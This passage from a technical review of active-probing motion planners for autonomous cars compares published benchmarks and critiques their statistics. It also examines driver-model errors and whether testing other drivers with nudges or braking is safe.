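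| Planner | Merge: success | Merge: collisions | Intersection: success | Intersection: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity-based | 94.6% | 6 | 93.2% | 7 |
| Earlier dual-control planner by Knaup and colleagues | 92.6% | 7 | 91.6% | 8 |
| Implicit dual control, based on Hu and Fisac | 91.4% | 8 | 90.4% | 8 |
| Information bonus, based on Sadigh and colleagues | 86.6% | 15 | 84.4% | 16 |
| CVaR without probing | 85.6% | 16 | 82.6% | 19 |

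The first two planners differ by 2 percentage points in the merge, which is within sampling error because the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points. Their collision numbers, 6 and 7, are also too close to distinguish them. Wang and colleagues tuned the other three rivals for the benchmark but left Knaup and colleagues' planner at its published settings, so that planner might have done better if tuned. It was also faster, completing the merge in 5.5 seconds on average, compared with 6.0 for the clarity-based planner.

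The 8-point lead over the information-bonus planner is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Wang and colleagues reimplemented that planner, and their version seems to have probed very little. In the merge, it used less than a tenth of the clarity-based planner's control effort and gained about a third as much information. Its average clarity was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 of the planner that didn't try to learn. The comparison may therefore reflect this version's settings more than the general merits of an information bonus.

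The clarity-based planner took 0.32 seconds to plan each step in the merge and 0.65 seconds at the intersection, while the simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds. The planner would need to be several times faster to run in a car.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of their planner to see what each contributed. They used 2,880 runs across both scenarios, varying the car's uncertainty, how much of the other vehicle it could see, the driver's aggressiveness and the value of α.

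| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time | Final clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best estimate as correct | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s | 0.61 |
| Fixed CVaR margin, no probing | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s | 0.58 |
| Probing, no adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s | 0.72 |
| Full planner | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s | 0.85 |

The fixed margin had the fewest collisions but was the slowest. The full planner was more than two seconds faster and succeeded more often, but its collision rate was 0.9%, compared with 0.5% for the fixed margin. Wang and colleagues don't state how many runs each version had. Even if each had all 2,880, the difference between 0.5% and 0.9% would be less than two standard errors. The difference between 2.1% and 0.9% would be clear with 2,880 runs per version, but borderline if the four versions split the 2,880 equally.

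Probing without the adaptive margin therefore probably caused extra collisions. The test didn't include a planner with the adaptive margin but no probing, so it can't show how much of the full planner's advantage came from probing and how much from relaxing the margin as ordinary driving revealed more about the other driver.

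## Does probing improve the driving or only the estimate?

In most studies that support probing, the planner that probes also differs in other ways from the planners it is compared with, so something other than probing could explain its better results. Researchers also tend to treat three claims as one: that probing improves the car's estimate of the driver, that a better estimate leads to better decisions, and that the benefit of those decisions outweighs the drawbacks of probing.

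In the lane-change example, a nudge can improve the car's estimate without improving its driving. When a slow truck forces the car to merge behind, a nudge sharpens the car's belief but can't change its decision. Without the truck, the car could signal instead. If signaling makes 60% of attentive drivers and 10% of distracted ones slow down, the car gains 0.21 bits of information and earns an average reward of 3.3. If a nudge still drew the original reactions, it would provide 0.40 bits, nearly twice as much, and slightly better decisions would raise the average reward to 3.4. But the nudge itself loses 0.2 units, which would reduce the reward to 3.2.

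Researchers can test whether probing improves the car's estimate just by comparing that estimate with the driver's true state, as Sadigh and colleagues did in 2016. To find out whether probing helps the driving more than it hurts it, they have to score whole drives by a car that probes and a passive car that doesn't. The passive car must be equally good at inferring the driver's state from ordinary driving. Otherwise, the result mixes the benefit of probing with the benefit of inferring the driver's state at all.

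### How much inference achieves by itself

*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) comes closest to separating better driving from a better estimate. In its simulations, a car has one kilometre to cross a four-lane freeway from the rightmost lane to the leftmost. Each surrounding driver's hidden state consists of eight traits, including desired speed, following gap and politeness. Crashes cannot happen in the simulation, so a run counts as unsafe if any vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared or slows below 15 metres per second.

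All five planners use versions of the same tree search, but they make different assumptions about the other drivers.

| Planner | What it assumes while planning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal drivers | Every driver has average traits | Often reaches the lane, but with many unsafe runs |
| No learning | Drivers' traits change at random at every step | Safe, but never reaches the lane more than 80% of the time |
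| Average estimate | The average of its current belief is correct | Usually better than the first two, but overconfident |
| QMDP | It will know every driver's traits after the next step | Better than the average estimate unless traits are closely linked |
| Full POMDP | Its belief will keep changing with the evidence | Equal to QMDP or better |

Compared with the two planners that infer nothing, the full planner typically either halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by 50%. But QMDP, whose objective doesn't reward probing, achieved much of this improvement.

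How the planners compared depended on how a driver's traits were related. In one version of the test, a single level of aggressiveness determined all eight traits, so a driver who wanted to go fast also followed closely and made no room for others. The car could then infer the traits it couldn't see from the ones it could. All three planners that inferred the drivers' traits did about equally well, and nearly as well as a planner that knew them. In another version, the traits were independent, so the car couldn't infer a driver's politeness from their speed. In that version, the full planner clearly outperformed QMDP but still fell well short of the planner that knew the traits.

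Even that lead doesn't measure the effect of probing alone, because a planner that expected to stay uncertain for longer would avoid QMDP's overconfidence without testing anyone. Sunberg and Kochenderfer also point out that their car could reach its goal without accepting a penalty to gather information. In their simulation, a vehicle that starts a lane change has to finish it, so the car can't move towards a lane to test a driver and then move back.

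Each planner ran at five settings, from bold to cautious, with 5,000 simulations per setting. A bold planner can look better than a cautious one by accepting more danger. Comparing planners across the whole range shows whether one reaches the lane more often than another at the same level of safety.

The performance of the planner that knows the drivers' traits is an upper limit on what learning those traits could achieve. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) recommend measuring this limit before developing a planner designed to approach it.

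### When waiting reveals nothing

Probing has a clearer advantage when ordinary driving provides almost no evidence. *Active Learning with Dual Model Predictive Path-Integral Control* (Knaup, D'sa and colleagues, 2023) simulates a car that has to merge between five closely spaced vehicles before its lane ends. In the simpler of the paper's two simulators, only one of the five drivers is friendly enough to yield, and only if the car tries to merge in front of that driver.

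This comparison does more than most to isolate the effect of predicting how the planner's belief will change. All three planners use the same driver model, cost function and search method, and they infer the drivers' traits in the same way, from a weighted set of sampled drivers. One passive planner treats its average estimate as correct, and the other averages over its belief but assumes that the belief won't change. The dual planner predicts how its belief will change as it drives.

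| | Average estimate | Fixed belief | Predicted belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful merges, simple simulator | 44% | 47% | 70% |
| Successful merges, detailed simulator | 37% | 31% | 67% |
| Average closest distance lengthwise | 1.74 m | 1.45 m | 1.90 m |
| Average peak acceleration | 1.89 m/s² | 1.21 m/s² | 2.55 m/s² |

The passive cars tended to hold a steady speed and wait for a gap, so they didn't learn which drivers would open one. In one run, the dual planner estimated that the nearest driver wouldn't yield, braked sharply to reach the next driver, and merged there. None of the planners caused a collision. With 100 trials per planner in the detailed simulator, the 30-point lead is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Accounting for uncertainty but not for future learning, as the fixed-belief planner does, brought no clear benefit.

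However, the scenario made information unusually valuable because Knaup and colleagues counted a merge behind the last vehicle as a failure, which left the car no safe alternative to finding a friendly driver. If merging behind earned nothing in the lane-change example, the information from a nudge would be worth 2.5 units instead of 1.4. Knaup's planners also started with an 80% probability that each driver was friendly, but the true probability in the simple simulator was 20%. This error may have hurt the passive cars more because they did less to correct it.

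A simpler planner might also have narrowed the dual planner's lead. An engineer could program a car to approach each driver in turn and drop back after two seconds if no gap opened. This car would probe drivers without maintaining a belief about their hidden states or calculating the value of information. Comparing its success rate with the dual planner's would show how much of the lead comes from trying several drivers and how much from choosing well among them.

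### When the costlier planner is worth running

Qi and colleagues compared explicit and implicit dual control with three simpler planners in the same ramp merge. Each planner had 600 runs, half with a cautious driver who would yield and half with an aggressive one who wouldn't. The trajectory cost in the table combines control effort with departures from the planned drive. No planner caused a collision.

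| Planner | Merges ahead | Trajectory cost | Peak acceleration | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares for the worst case | 1.0% | 578.8 | 3.39 m/s² | 0.047 s |
| Several futures, driver doesn't react | 4.6% | 314.8 | 2.21 m/s² | 0.324 s |
| Several futures, driver reacts | 24.6% | 109.7 | 1.02 m/s² | 0.431 s |
| Explicit dual control | 47.3% | 80.6 | 1.52 m/s² | 0.434 s |
| Implicit dual control | 43.0% | 68.9 | 0.93 m/s² | 1.148 s |
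| Switches between planners | 44.8% | 72.3 | 0.88 m/s² | 0.313 s |

Predicting that the driver would react cut the cost by 205 units. Implicit dual control cut it by another 41, or 37% of what was left. But the reactive planner treats cautious and aggressive drivers as equally likely throughout, even after the driver has started to yield. The 37% therefore includes any gain the car could have made by watching the driver without probing.

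That share could be large because of how the simulated drivers behave. Once the car is within a set distance, a cautious driver aims for a speed slightly below the car's and an aggressive driver for one slightly above. The difference between them is the same whatever the car does within that distance. The car can start learning earlier by getting into range sooner, but after that a passive car that keeps a belief about the driver would learn just as fast.

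The explicit planner's result has a different explanation. In its published formulas, the belief affects only the bonus, which grows as the car gets closer to the driver and shrinks as the car becomes certain about the driver. The planner's predictions still give cautious and aggressive drivers equal weight, so what it learns doesn't improve its predictions. Most likely, the bonus led the car to move forward and cautious drivers made way for it. A planner with a larger reward for progress might have done the same without learning anything.

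The explicit planner merged ahead more often than the implicit one, but the difference is within sampling error, and its trajectory cost was 17% higher. Qi and colleagues attribute the higher cost to unnecessary probing. The bonus also keeps growing as the car moves closer than the set distance, even though there is no more information to gain there.

Implicit dual control had the lowest trajectory cost, but it took 1.148 seconds to plan a step that lasts 0.05 seconds. To find out when the extra computation was worthwhile, Qi and colleagues simulated more than 10,000 situations and labelled each with the simplest planner whose score came close to the best. They used these labels to train the network that switches between planners. The network selected implicit dual control for only 1.4% of steps, the reactive planner for 42.3% and the worst-case planner for 56.3%. Compared with using implicit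 dual control at every step, switching raised trajectory cost by 5% and cut average planning time by 73%.

In one merge, the network used implicit dual control for 8.6% of the drive, around the time of a probe. When the researchers ran implicit dual control throughout the same scenario, the car accelerated briefly after 0.6 seconds, saw the driver yield, and merged ahead. Cars with the other planners merged behind the driver. The score used for labelling gave extra credit for merging ahead, so the 1.4% partly reflects how much the researchers valued that outcome. They also started most runs close to a conflict, so the share would probably be lower in everyday driving.

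### Choosing among several drivers

*Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning* (Gadginmath, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) tests a car that has to change lanes among three other vehicles. A predictor supplies three possible trajectories for each vehicle, and the planner adjusts the probabilities of these trajectories using the noisily rational model. The planner also adds a bonus for plans that would change its belief about how much each driver cares about speed, distance and lane position.

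In two of the lane-change scenarios, one driver was defensive and the other two were aggressive. The car identified the defensive driver each time and merged in front of that driver, so its better estimate led to a useful decision. Gadginmath and colleagues also report that their planner was safer and completed its task more often than a planner that doesn't probe. But the two planners also measure risk differently, so we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement comes from probing.

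The bonus is only loosely related to expected information gain. It gives the three possible trajectories equal weight, so a reaction that the car considers very unlikely counts as much as the most likely one. The planner is also meant to stop probing a driver when the risk is too high, with the threshold set at 5. But in the published formula, risk is a trajectory's probability multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2, so it can't exceed 2. Unless the simulations scaled risk differently, this safeguard never took effect.

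### When a probe should pay

The lane-change example makes it possible to calculate how different the reactions have to be. Let s₁ be the probability that an attentive driver slows after a nudge, and s₂ the probability that a distracted driver does. If the two kinds of driver are equally likely and the car merges ahead only when the driver slows, the information is worth

4s₁ − 11s₂.

When the formula gives a negative value, the car should merge behind the driver however the driver responds, so the information is worth nothing. With the original probabilities of slowing, 0.9 for attentive drivers and 0.2 for distracted ones, the formula gives 1.4, well above the nudge's cost of 0.2. It weights a distracted driver's probability of slowing almost three times as heavily as an attentive driver's because merging ahead of a distracted driver is so bad. If distracted drivers slowed 31% of the time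 instead of 20%, the information would be worth less than the nudge's cost, although the car would still learn a good deal about the driver.

For probing to improve the driving, the information must also be able to change the car's decision. A slow truck ahead or a long gap behind the driver can make the decision the same whatever the car learns. At the opposite extreme, the car in the merging test by Knaup and colleagues could succeed only by finding the right driver.

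The car also needs time to use what it learns. Suppose the gap ahead might close before the driver reacts, whatever the driver's state, and that the car then merges behind. The information is worth 1.4 units only if the gap stays open, so the nudge is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the gap is below 86%. If the nudge cost 1 unit, that limit would fall to 29%.

Finally, for probing to help, the car must be unlikely to learn the same thing without it. In the freeway simulations where a single level of aggressiveness determined all of a driver's traits, ordinary driving revealed nearly everything the car needed. But in dense merging traffic, a friendly driver may look like an aggressive one until somebody tries to enter the gap.

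### The simulated driver and the planner's model

Most of these tests give the planner an accurate description of the drivers it will meet. The traffic in Knaup and colleagues' simulations follows the same car-following formula that the planner uses to predict it, and Qi and colleagues' implicit planner is given exact models of both possible driver types. Gadginmath and colleagues vary the drivers' controllers, but in the lane-change test the drivers' behavior depends on the same three factors as in the planner's model. Hu and Fisac's tests have the same limitation.

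This favors probing because a planner that probes relies heavily on how it interprets each reaction. Suppose distracted drivers slow after 35% of nudges, perhaps because they notice a large shape moving at the edge of their vision, but the car's model still assumes 20%. The car nudges, sees the driver slow, and merges ahead. Its average reward is 1.55, less than the 2 it would earn by merging behind without a nudge. In a simulation where distracted drivers slow exactly 20% of the time, the same planner earns 3.2 and appears clearly better.

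Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested some errors of this kind. When they made the drivers' traits vary more than the planners expected, performance dropped significantly, both in absolute terms and relative to the planner that knew the traits. When the traits varied less than expected, the planners lost little. So Sunberg and Kochenderfer recommend starting with a belief that covers a wider range of drivers than the car is likely to meet. But the drivers in these tests still followed the planners' formulas, only with more extreme settings. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the driver model the main weakness of their study, because its formulas were originally meant for simulating large-scale traffic flow.

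Researchers who propose a planner usually also build the versions of the rival methods they compare it with, and they know their own planner best. For example, the version of the information-bonus planner in Wang and colleagues' 5,000-encounter comparison seems to have hardly probed. The explicit planner in Qi and colleagues' test rewards closeness to an uncertain driver, whereas Sadigh and colleagues' original rewards a fall in entropy. The higher cost of the planner in Qi and colleagues' test therefore shows that its bonus was worse than implicit dual control, but not that every bonus would be. Even Sunberg and Kochenderfer used a POMDP solver they developed themselves.

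### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would compare versions of one car with the same task reward, driver model, inference method and shield. Each version would add one ability to the previous one.

| Version of the car | What its lead over the row above would measure |
|---|---|
| Ignores evidence about the driver | (starting point) |
| Infers the driver's state, but plans as if its belief won't change | Inference |
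| Expects to learn, but assumes that its actions don't affect what it learns | Readiness to wait for evidence |
| Predicts how its actions affect what it learns | Probing |
| Knows the driver's state | What the car still had to learn |

Most published comparisons leave out the third version, although SHARP's tree planner already works in a similar way. Without the third version as a comparison, the benefit attributed to probing also includes the benefit of choosing when to wait.

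The test would need one more car, which makes the same opening movements as the probing car and then ignores the driver's reaction. If this car did almost as well as the probing car, the benefit would come from making other drivers give way rather than from learning about them. The explicit planner's results in the ramp merge make this a real possibility.

A test of whether probing improves the driving should use human drivers, or at least driver models that are fitted to recorded reactions and differ in type from the model the car uses. An independent team should tune every version with the same effort and compare them across settings from bold to cautious. The test should include ordinary traffic as well as difficult merges. Its score should count braking by other drivers, since a car can easily improve its own drive by making theirs worse.

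Collisions would be too rare to be the main measure. Researchers would need about 4,700 encounters for each version of the car to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 1% to 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible in simulation but hardly with human participants, so a study with people would have to measure more frequent events, such as hard braking and failed merges.

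## Do real drivers react as the models predict?

Most of the evidence for probing comes from simulated drivers, whose reactions are computed from formulas. The main test with human drivers is the user study that Sadigh and colleagues published with their 2016 planner. Eight people aged 21 to 26 took part, each with a licence and at least two years of driving experience. They used a two-dimensional driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and faced the same three situations as the simulated drivers, two on a highway and one at an intersection.

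Each participant drove under four conditions. The car either used the information bonus or estimated the driver's state passively, and the participant either paid attention to the road and tried to avoid collisions or played a game on a phone. Throughout each drive, Sadigh and colleagues recorded the probability the car assigned to the driver being attentive.

Across both cars, this probability averaged 0.66 for attentive participants and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active car told the two groups apart better than the passive car. Sadigh and colleagues graph this difference but don't report separate averages for the two cars. The combined averages include the start of each drive, when the car had little data, so they probably understate how certain it became by the end.

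The difference came from how the participants drove. When the active car nudged or braked, attentive participants stayed farther from it than distracted ones did, and at the intersection they slowed down and did not cross. With the passive car, the two groups drove much more alike. The active car also adjusted to what it observed, moving back into its own lane, braking less, or backing out of the intersection if the participant was distracted. The driver model was based on one person's recorded driving and adjusted by hand, yet it was good enough for the car to produce these differences in eight other people.

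### What eight people can show

The published statistics make the result look more certain than a study of eight people can support. An F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the variation expected by chance. The study's F was 3,080.3 for the difference between attentive and distracted participants, and 1,444.8 for the interaction, which tests whether that difference depended on the car.

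If the analysis had used one average per person and condition, an F of 3,080 would mean that the difference of 0.32 was about 55 times its standard error. With eight people, that would require the difference to be almost identical for everyone, with a standard deviation of only 0.016. People playing a phone game while driving are unlikely to be that uniform.

More likely, the analysis counted many moments from each drive as separate observations, which fits its use of time as a covariate. The car calculates each belief from the previous one, so neighbouring moments are nearly identical. If each drive contributed 100 such moments, counting them separately would multiply F by about 100. The corrected F for the interaction would then be about 14, which is still significant with eight people. With 500 moments, it would be about 3, which is not significant. The paper doesn't give the degrees of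 freedom, so readers can't tell which figure is closer.

The effect may well be real. If the active car's estimate was better for all eight participants, chance alone would produce that result only once in 256 studies. Reporting how many participants showed the effect would therefore have been more informative than reporting the F values.

The instructions also made the car's task easier. The car could recognize only two states, and Sadigh and colleagues asked participants to drive in ways that matched them. They told the attentive participants to avoid collisions, which the model also assumes attentive drivers try to do. No participant was asked to watch the car closely and refuse to make room. The study measured only the car's estimate of the driver's state, so it doesn't show whether probing shortened the trip or made it safer.

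### Later tests with people

Later tests of probing on human drivers are hard to find. Chen and colleagues recorded ten people driving in a simulator, but then probed simulated drivers built from the recordings. In Knaup and colleagues' trials with small-scale cars, a human operator opened the gap, but followed a rule fixed in advance.

The closest follow-up, *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025), extends the 2016 method to crowds, using pedestrians in a computer game. The hidden state is personality, described by the psychologist Hans Eysenck's three traits of psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism. Twenty adults filled in a 48-question personality test, then spent 160 seconds steering a dot towards targets through a crowd of other dots. They were not told that one of the other dots was a probing robot.

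The robot's estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the questionnaire results, and it correctly classified 70% of the participants as "aggressive" or "shy". Always guessing "aggressive" would have been right for 55% of them. In a study of this size, guesses that each had a 55% chance of being right would match or beat the robot's score about 13% of the time.

This study also has a problem with its unit of analysis. Ji and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for a correlation of 0.47, but with 20 people it would be about 0.02. The reported value would fit an analysis of 60 values, three per person, which are not independent.

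Every participant in the game met the active robot, so the game can't show whether probing helped. Ji and colleagues compared active and passive robots in a separate test, in which the same 20 people watched videos of simulated crowds and judged the personalities of highlighted figures. They were right 81.5% of the time when the robot was active and 63.9% when it was passive. With only five figures in the crowd, they were right 78.8% of the time with the active robot and 40.9% with the passive one. With 30 figures, they were right 83.3% of the time even with the passive robot, because the figures kept running into each other. The figures followed a formula, so the test shows that probing makes simulated behavior easier to read, but not whether it does the same for human behavior.

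In a last experiment, seven autistic participants, aged 9 to 20, and eight neurotypical ones, aged 10 to 16, each played a version of the game six times over three days. The robot's estimates became more certain for the autistic participants, and it gave them more extreme scores. Ji and colleagues think this is because they moved more consistently, so each observation pushed the robot's belief in the same direction. A confident estimate may therefore reflect repetitive behavior as much as a strong trait. The neurotypical participants' scores varied more between sessions, with an agreement of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. A car that meets a driver once, for a few seconds, cannot average out such variation.

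### A driver who fits none of the states

The car uses Bayes' rule to compare only the driver states on its list. If the driver's true state isn't on the list, the probabilities still have to add up to one, so more evidence makes the car more certain of whichever listed state fits the driver's behavior best, even though that state is wrong.

Sadigh notes in her thesis that some drivers are aggressive enough not to brake even when the car merges in front of them. Suppose the car in the lane-change example meets such a driver, who is attentive but has decided not to yield. The car nudges, the driver doesn't slow, and the probability the car assigns to "attentive" falls from 0.5 to 0.11, as before. A second nudge with the same result lowers it to 0.015. Entropy has dropped from one bit to about 0.12, so a planner with an information bonus has earned most of the available reward, even though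 the car now assigns a probability of more than 98% to the wrong state, "distracted".

This mistake does no harm if the car merges behind, which is the right choice for both kinds of driver, but it matters when the car relies on what a distracted driver would do next. Suppose the car pulls ahead to merge further up the road because it predicts that the distracted driver will hold their speed. Driving 3 metres per second faster would then put it 12 metres ahead after four seconds. If the driver sees this and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the lead is only 4 metres.

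Even small errors in a model can shift the estimates. Ji and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a standard formula for how people walk through crowds, and their robot used the network to interpret what it observed. When they simulated walkers with the original formula instead, the robot could still separate aggressive, normal and shy walkers, but it overestimated how aggressive the normal ones were. A similar error in a car could make it give way to drivers who would have let it in.

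### A test that changes the driver

A test can also change the driver's state, so an estimate that was correct before the test may become outdated. Planners that treat the state as fixed can't represent this change.

Suppose that a quarter of attentive drivers slow down by reflex when the car nudges, then resent it and speed up to close the gap. Merging ahead of one of these drivers has a reward of −5, because someone has to brake hard. After a driver slows, the car still correctly assigns a probability of 0.82 to the driver having been attentive. But the expected reward for merging ahead is now about 1.5, which is less than the 2 for merging behind. The planner still calculates it as 4.5, so it merges ahead.

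It can be hard to tell from the belief alone whether the car has learned about the driver or changed them. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, the simulated driver who first seemed aggressive and later yielded may never have been aggressive, or may have resisted at first and then given in. The paper describes probing as both a test and a signal, so either explanation is possible. The difference hardly matters for the current merge, but it does if the car meets the same driver again a minute later, because a driver who gave in once under pressure may not do so again.

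### Drivers who also read the car

In Sadigh's model, the driver responds to the car's plan but doesn't try to influence it. Ji and colleagues make the same assumption about people in a crowd. But a driver who sees a car drift towards their lane will usually wonder why, and may react in a way meant to change what the car does.

*Pride and Prejudice*, from June 2026, models a lane change in which each driver tries to infer the other's hidden state. The driver changing lanes chooses a movement partly to signal how badly they need to move over. The other driver infers this need, predicts the next movement and reacts, which shows how determined they are to keep their place. The model includes no further levels of reasoning because people rarely reason any further about what others think of them.

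This model can reward a movement for making the driver's own intention clear, which the paper calls pride, or for how much information it is expected to give about the other driver, which the paper calls inquiry. The researchers used 24 necessary and 16 optional lane changes from NGSIM, a collection of recorded highway traffic, to estimate how much weight real drivers give each reward. For the necessary lane changes, including both rewards reduced the average error in predicting the vehicle's position three seconds ahead from 1.72 to 1.46 metres. With pride but not inquiry, the error was 1.57 metres. The test data came from the same lane changes as the training data, so these figures don't measure how well the model predicts a driver it hasn't seen before.

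One driver in the recordings slowed down before moving over. A model based only on speed, comfort and safety predicted that the driver would stay in the lane and accelerate. The model with inquiry predicted the slowing, because slowing down would draw a more revealing reaction from the vehicle in the next lane. Some people may therefore probe each other in ordinary traffic. But the weight on inquiry was close to zero on average and varied a lot between drivers. The average weight on pride was negative, which suggests that people generally avoid showing their intentions clearly when they change lanes.

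The model also predicts that drivers who don't mind following closely will block someone moving over by speeding up instead of slowing down. In the lane-change example, an attentive driver normally slows after a nudge because holding speed might lead to a collision. But the car merges ahead only if the driver slows, so drivers who know this can hold their speed, let the car conclude that they are distracted, and keep their place with little risk. The test depends on attentive drivers having a reason to slow, and the car's caution removes it.

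If a third of attentive drivers learn to do this, the car no longer gains anything overall from the nudge. The remaining two-thirds still slow with probability 0.9, so attentive drivers now slow 60% of the time overall. By the formula from the same example, the information is worth 4 × 0.6 − 11 × 0.2 = 0.2 units, exactly what the car loses by nudging. A car could make drivers slow again by sometimes merging anyway, but this would make a collision more likely. A study where each participant meets the car a few times and has no reason to hurry would not show any of this. It would show up, if at all, after months of traffic in which people learn how automated cars behave. *Pride and Prejudice* cites earlier work suggesting that human drivers may already take advantage of how cautious these cars are.

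The paper also includes an experiment with ten people, who drove in five pairs at two connected simulators. In each pair, one driver changed lanes while the other drove straight, and afterwards both rated how clearly they had expressed themselves and how well they had understood the other driver. The model's measure of how much a driver had revealed explained only 12% of the variation in how well the other driver felt they had understood (p = 0.08). According to the paper, the experiment supports applying the model to encounters between people and automated cars. But people drove both vehicles, so the experiment doesn't show how anyone reacts when an automated car tests them.

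### Better models of the driver

The most direct remedy is to add the missing driver state to the list. This helps only if the car also records reactions in enough detail to tell the new state from the old ones. The table below adds an attentive driver who won't yield to the lane-change example, and splits "does not slow" into holding speed and speeding up.

| Reaction to a nudge | Attentive, yields | Distracted | Attentive, won't yield |
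|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Holds speed | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Speeds up | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

If the car initially considers all three states equally likely and the driver speeds up, the probability it assigns to "won't yield" rises to 0.90. If its model included only the first two states, the same reaction would lead it to assign a probability of 0.71 to "distracted". But if the driver holds their speed, the three-state model assigns 0.64 to "distracted" and 0.30 to "won't yield". The car would need a different test to tell these two states apart, such as a turn signal or a second nudge from further ahead.

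Longer lists also take more evidence to narrow down and more computation to plan with. The planner with three intents and several ways of carrying out each is one compromise. Ji and colleagues measure personality on three dimensions but use a limited set of representative types, because updating a continuous belief for every person took too long.

No list of states will cover every driver, so the car also needs to measure whether its model fits the driver at all. Tian and colleagues' safety monitor does this, widening its margin when the driver's behavior becomes hard to explain. A simpler method is to add a state called "none of these", in which all three reactions are equally likely. Suppose a car that models only yielding and distracted drivers gives this state a probability of 0.1 and splits the rest evenly between the other two. If the driver speeds up after a nudge, the probability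 of "none of these" rises to 0.51, and if they do it again, to 0.89. The car can then stop relying on its predictions and keep its distance.

This check works only when the driver does something that is unlikely under every state the model lists. A driver who refuses to yield by holding their speed does what the model expects of a distracted driver, so the car would become more confident in its model while misjudging the person. A driver who blocks the car on purpose has good reason to react this way, so confidence estimates offer the least protection against calculating drivers.

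Drivers who change call for a different remedy, which is to let the hidden state move between steps. If T(θ′ | θ) is the probability that a driver in state θ will be in state θ′ one step later, the update becomes

b′(θ′) ∝ P(h | x, a, θ′) · Σ T(θ′ | θ) b(θ),

where the sum is over the driver's possible earlier states θ. This is the update for a *hidden Markov model*. It makes the car forget old evidence gradually. Suppose a driver ignores two nudges while reading a message, then looks up and slows at the third. With a fixed state, the car's belief in "attentive" rises only from 0.015 to 0.07. If the car allows a 10% chance of switching between attentive and distracted at each step, the belief reaches 0.39.

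Forgetting also limits how long a good result lasts. If the driver slows after a nudge, the car's belief is 0.82, but without new observations it would fall to 0.75 after one step and 0.70 after two. Merging ahead is the better choice only when the belief is at least 0.73, so the car has to merge within one step or test the driver again.

Engineers can estimate the probabilities of switching between states from recorded traffic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Interpretable Internal States of Merging Tasks at Highway On-Ramps*, fitted a hidden Markov model to 789 merges filmed at a highway entrance in China. They found that three states could describe how a merge unfolds, but these states describe the whole interaction between the vehicles, not one driver's attention or temper. They also used only merges they had classified as courteous, so their model can't show how a cooperative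 encounter turns into a hostile one.

A standard hidden Markov model also leaves out the car's effect on the driver's state. T doesn't depend on the car's action, so the driver is as likely to turn aggressive when the car keeps its lane as when it nudges. To predict the effect of a test, the planner would need T(θ′ | θ, a), with separate probabilities for each action. Wang, Lyu and Dolan suggest a similar change to their own planner, which would learn how a driver adapts to the car instead of assuming that the driver doesn't adapt. Recorded traffic offers some evidence of how drivers adapt, since human drivers nudge each other too, but people may react differently to a nudge from a car that they know has no driver.

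## Is it safe and acceptable to test other drivers?

A car most needs to identify distracted drivers, who are also the least able to react if the test goes wrong. In the lane-change example, four out of five distracted drivers carry on after a nudge. The car can infer from this that they are probably distracted, but they also do nothing to keep the two vehicles apart, so the car alone has to prevent a collision during the test.

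Testing a driver by braking in front of them is safe only if the car can end the test without the driver's help, and does so early. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second, with the driver 15 metres behind. The car brakes at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds, then holds its new speed of 16 metres per second. An attentive driver brakes too, but one who is looking at a phone doesn't, and hits the car less than five seconds after it starts braking. If the car instead accelerates back to 20 at the same rate straight after braking, the gap shrinks to 7 metres and stays there.

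Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 car backed off from distracted participants, which the researchers attribute to the planner's score weighing safety against learning about the driver. But the car learns that a driver is distracted from the driver's failure to react, so it has already exposed that driver to some risk by the time it retreats. Retreating also takes room, and a car can reverse out of an intersection only if nobody is waiting behind it. The study's scenarios had only two vehicles, so this problem never arose.

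### Penalties and constraints

In the limitations section of her thesis chapter on probing, Sadigh reports that the planner's nominal reward function was inadequate. The car sometimes came dangerously close to the human-driven vehicle or collided with it, and at other times it went off the road or oscillated in its lane. The nominal reward balances safety against reaching a goal and excludes the information bonus, so her report doesn't show that probing caused the collisions. A flawed nominal reward is still a serious problem for probing, because the 2016 planner relied on it to keep its tests safe.

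The planner treats a collision as a penalty, which a large enough gain elsewhere in the score can outweigh. At even odds, the earlier nudge has a 0.5% chance of contact. If contact has a penalty of 100 units, the expected loss is 0.5 from contact plus 0.2 for comfort and distance, or 0.7 in total. The nudge provides 0.40 bits of information, so the car makes it whenever λ is above about 1.8. Doubling the contact penalty only raises that threshold to about 3.

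A *constraint* removes unsafe plans before the planner compares scores. The earlier 0.2% limit on the chance of contact rules out this nudge at any value of λ. The 2016 planner could not enforce such a rule directly, because its optimization method, L-BFGS, is designed for problems without constraints.

Penalties are also common in driving research that doesn't involve probing. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) write in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that researchers who train cars by reinforcement learning have long treated safety only as a penalty for collisions. Under such a reward, missing another vehicle by ten centimetres scores as well as missing it by ten metres. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies eight simple checks to published reward functions for driving and finds flaws in nearly all of them. Adding an information bonus to a flawed task reward gives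 the car another incentive to exploit the flaw.

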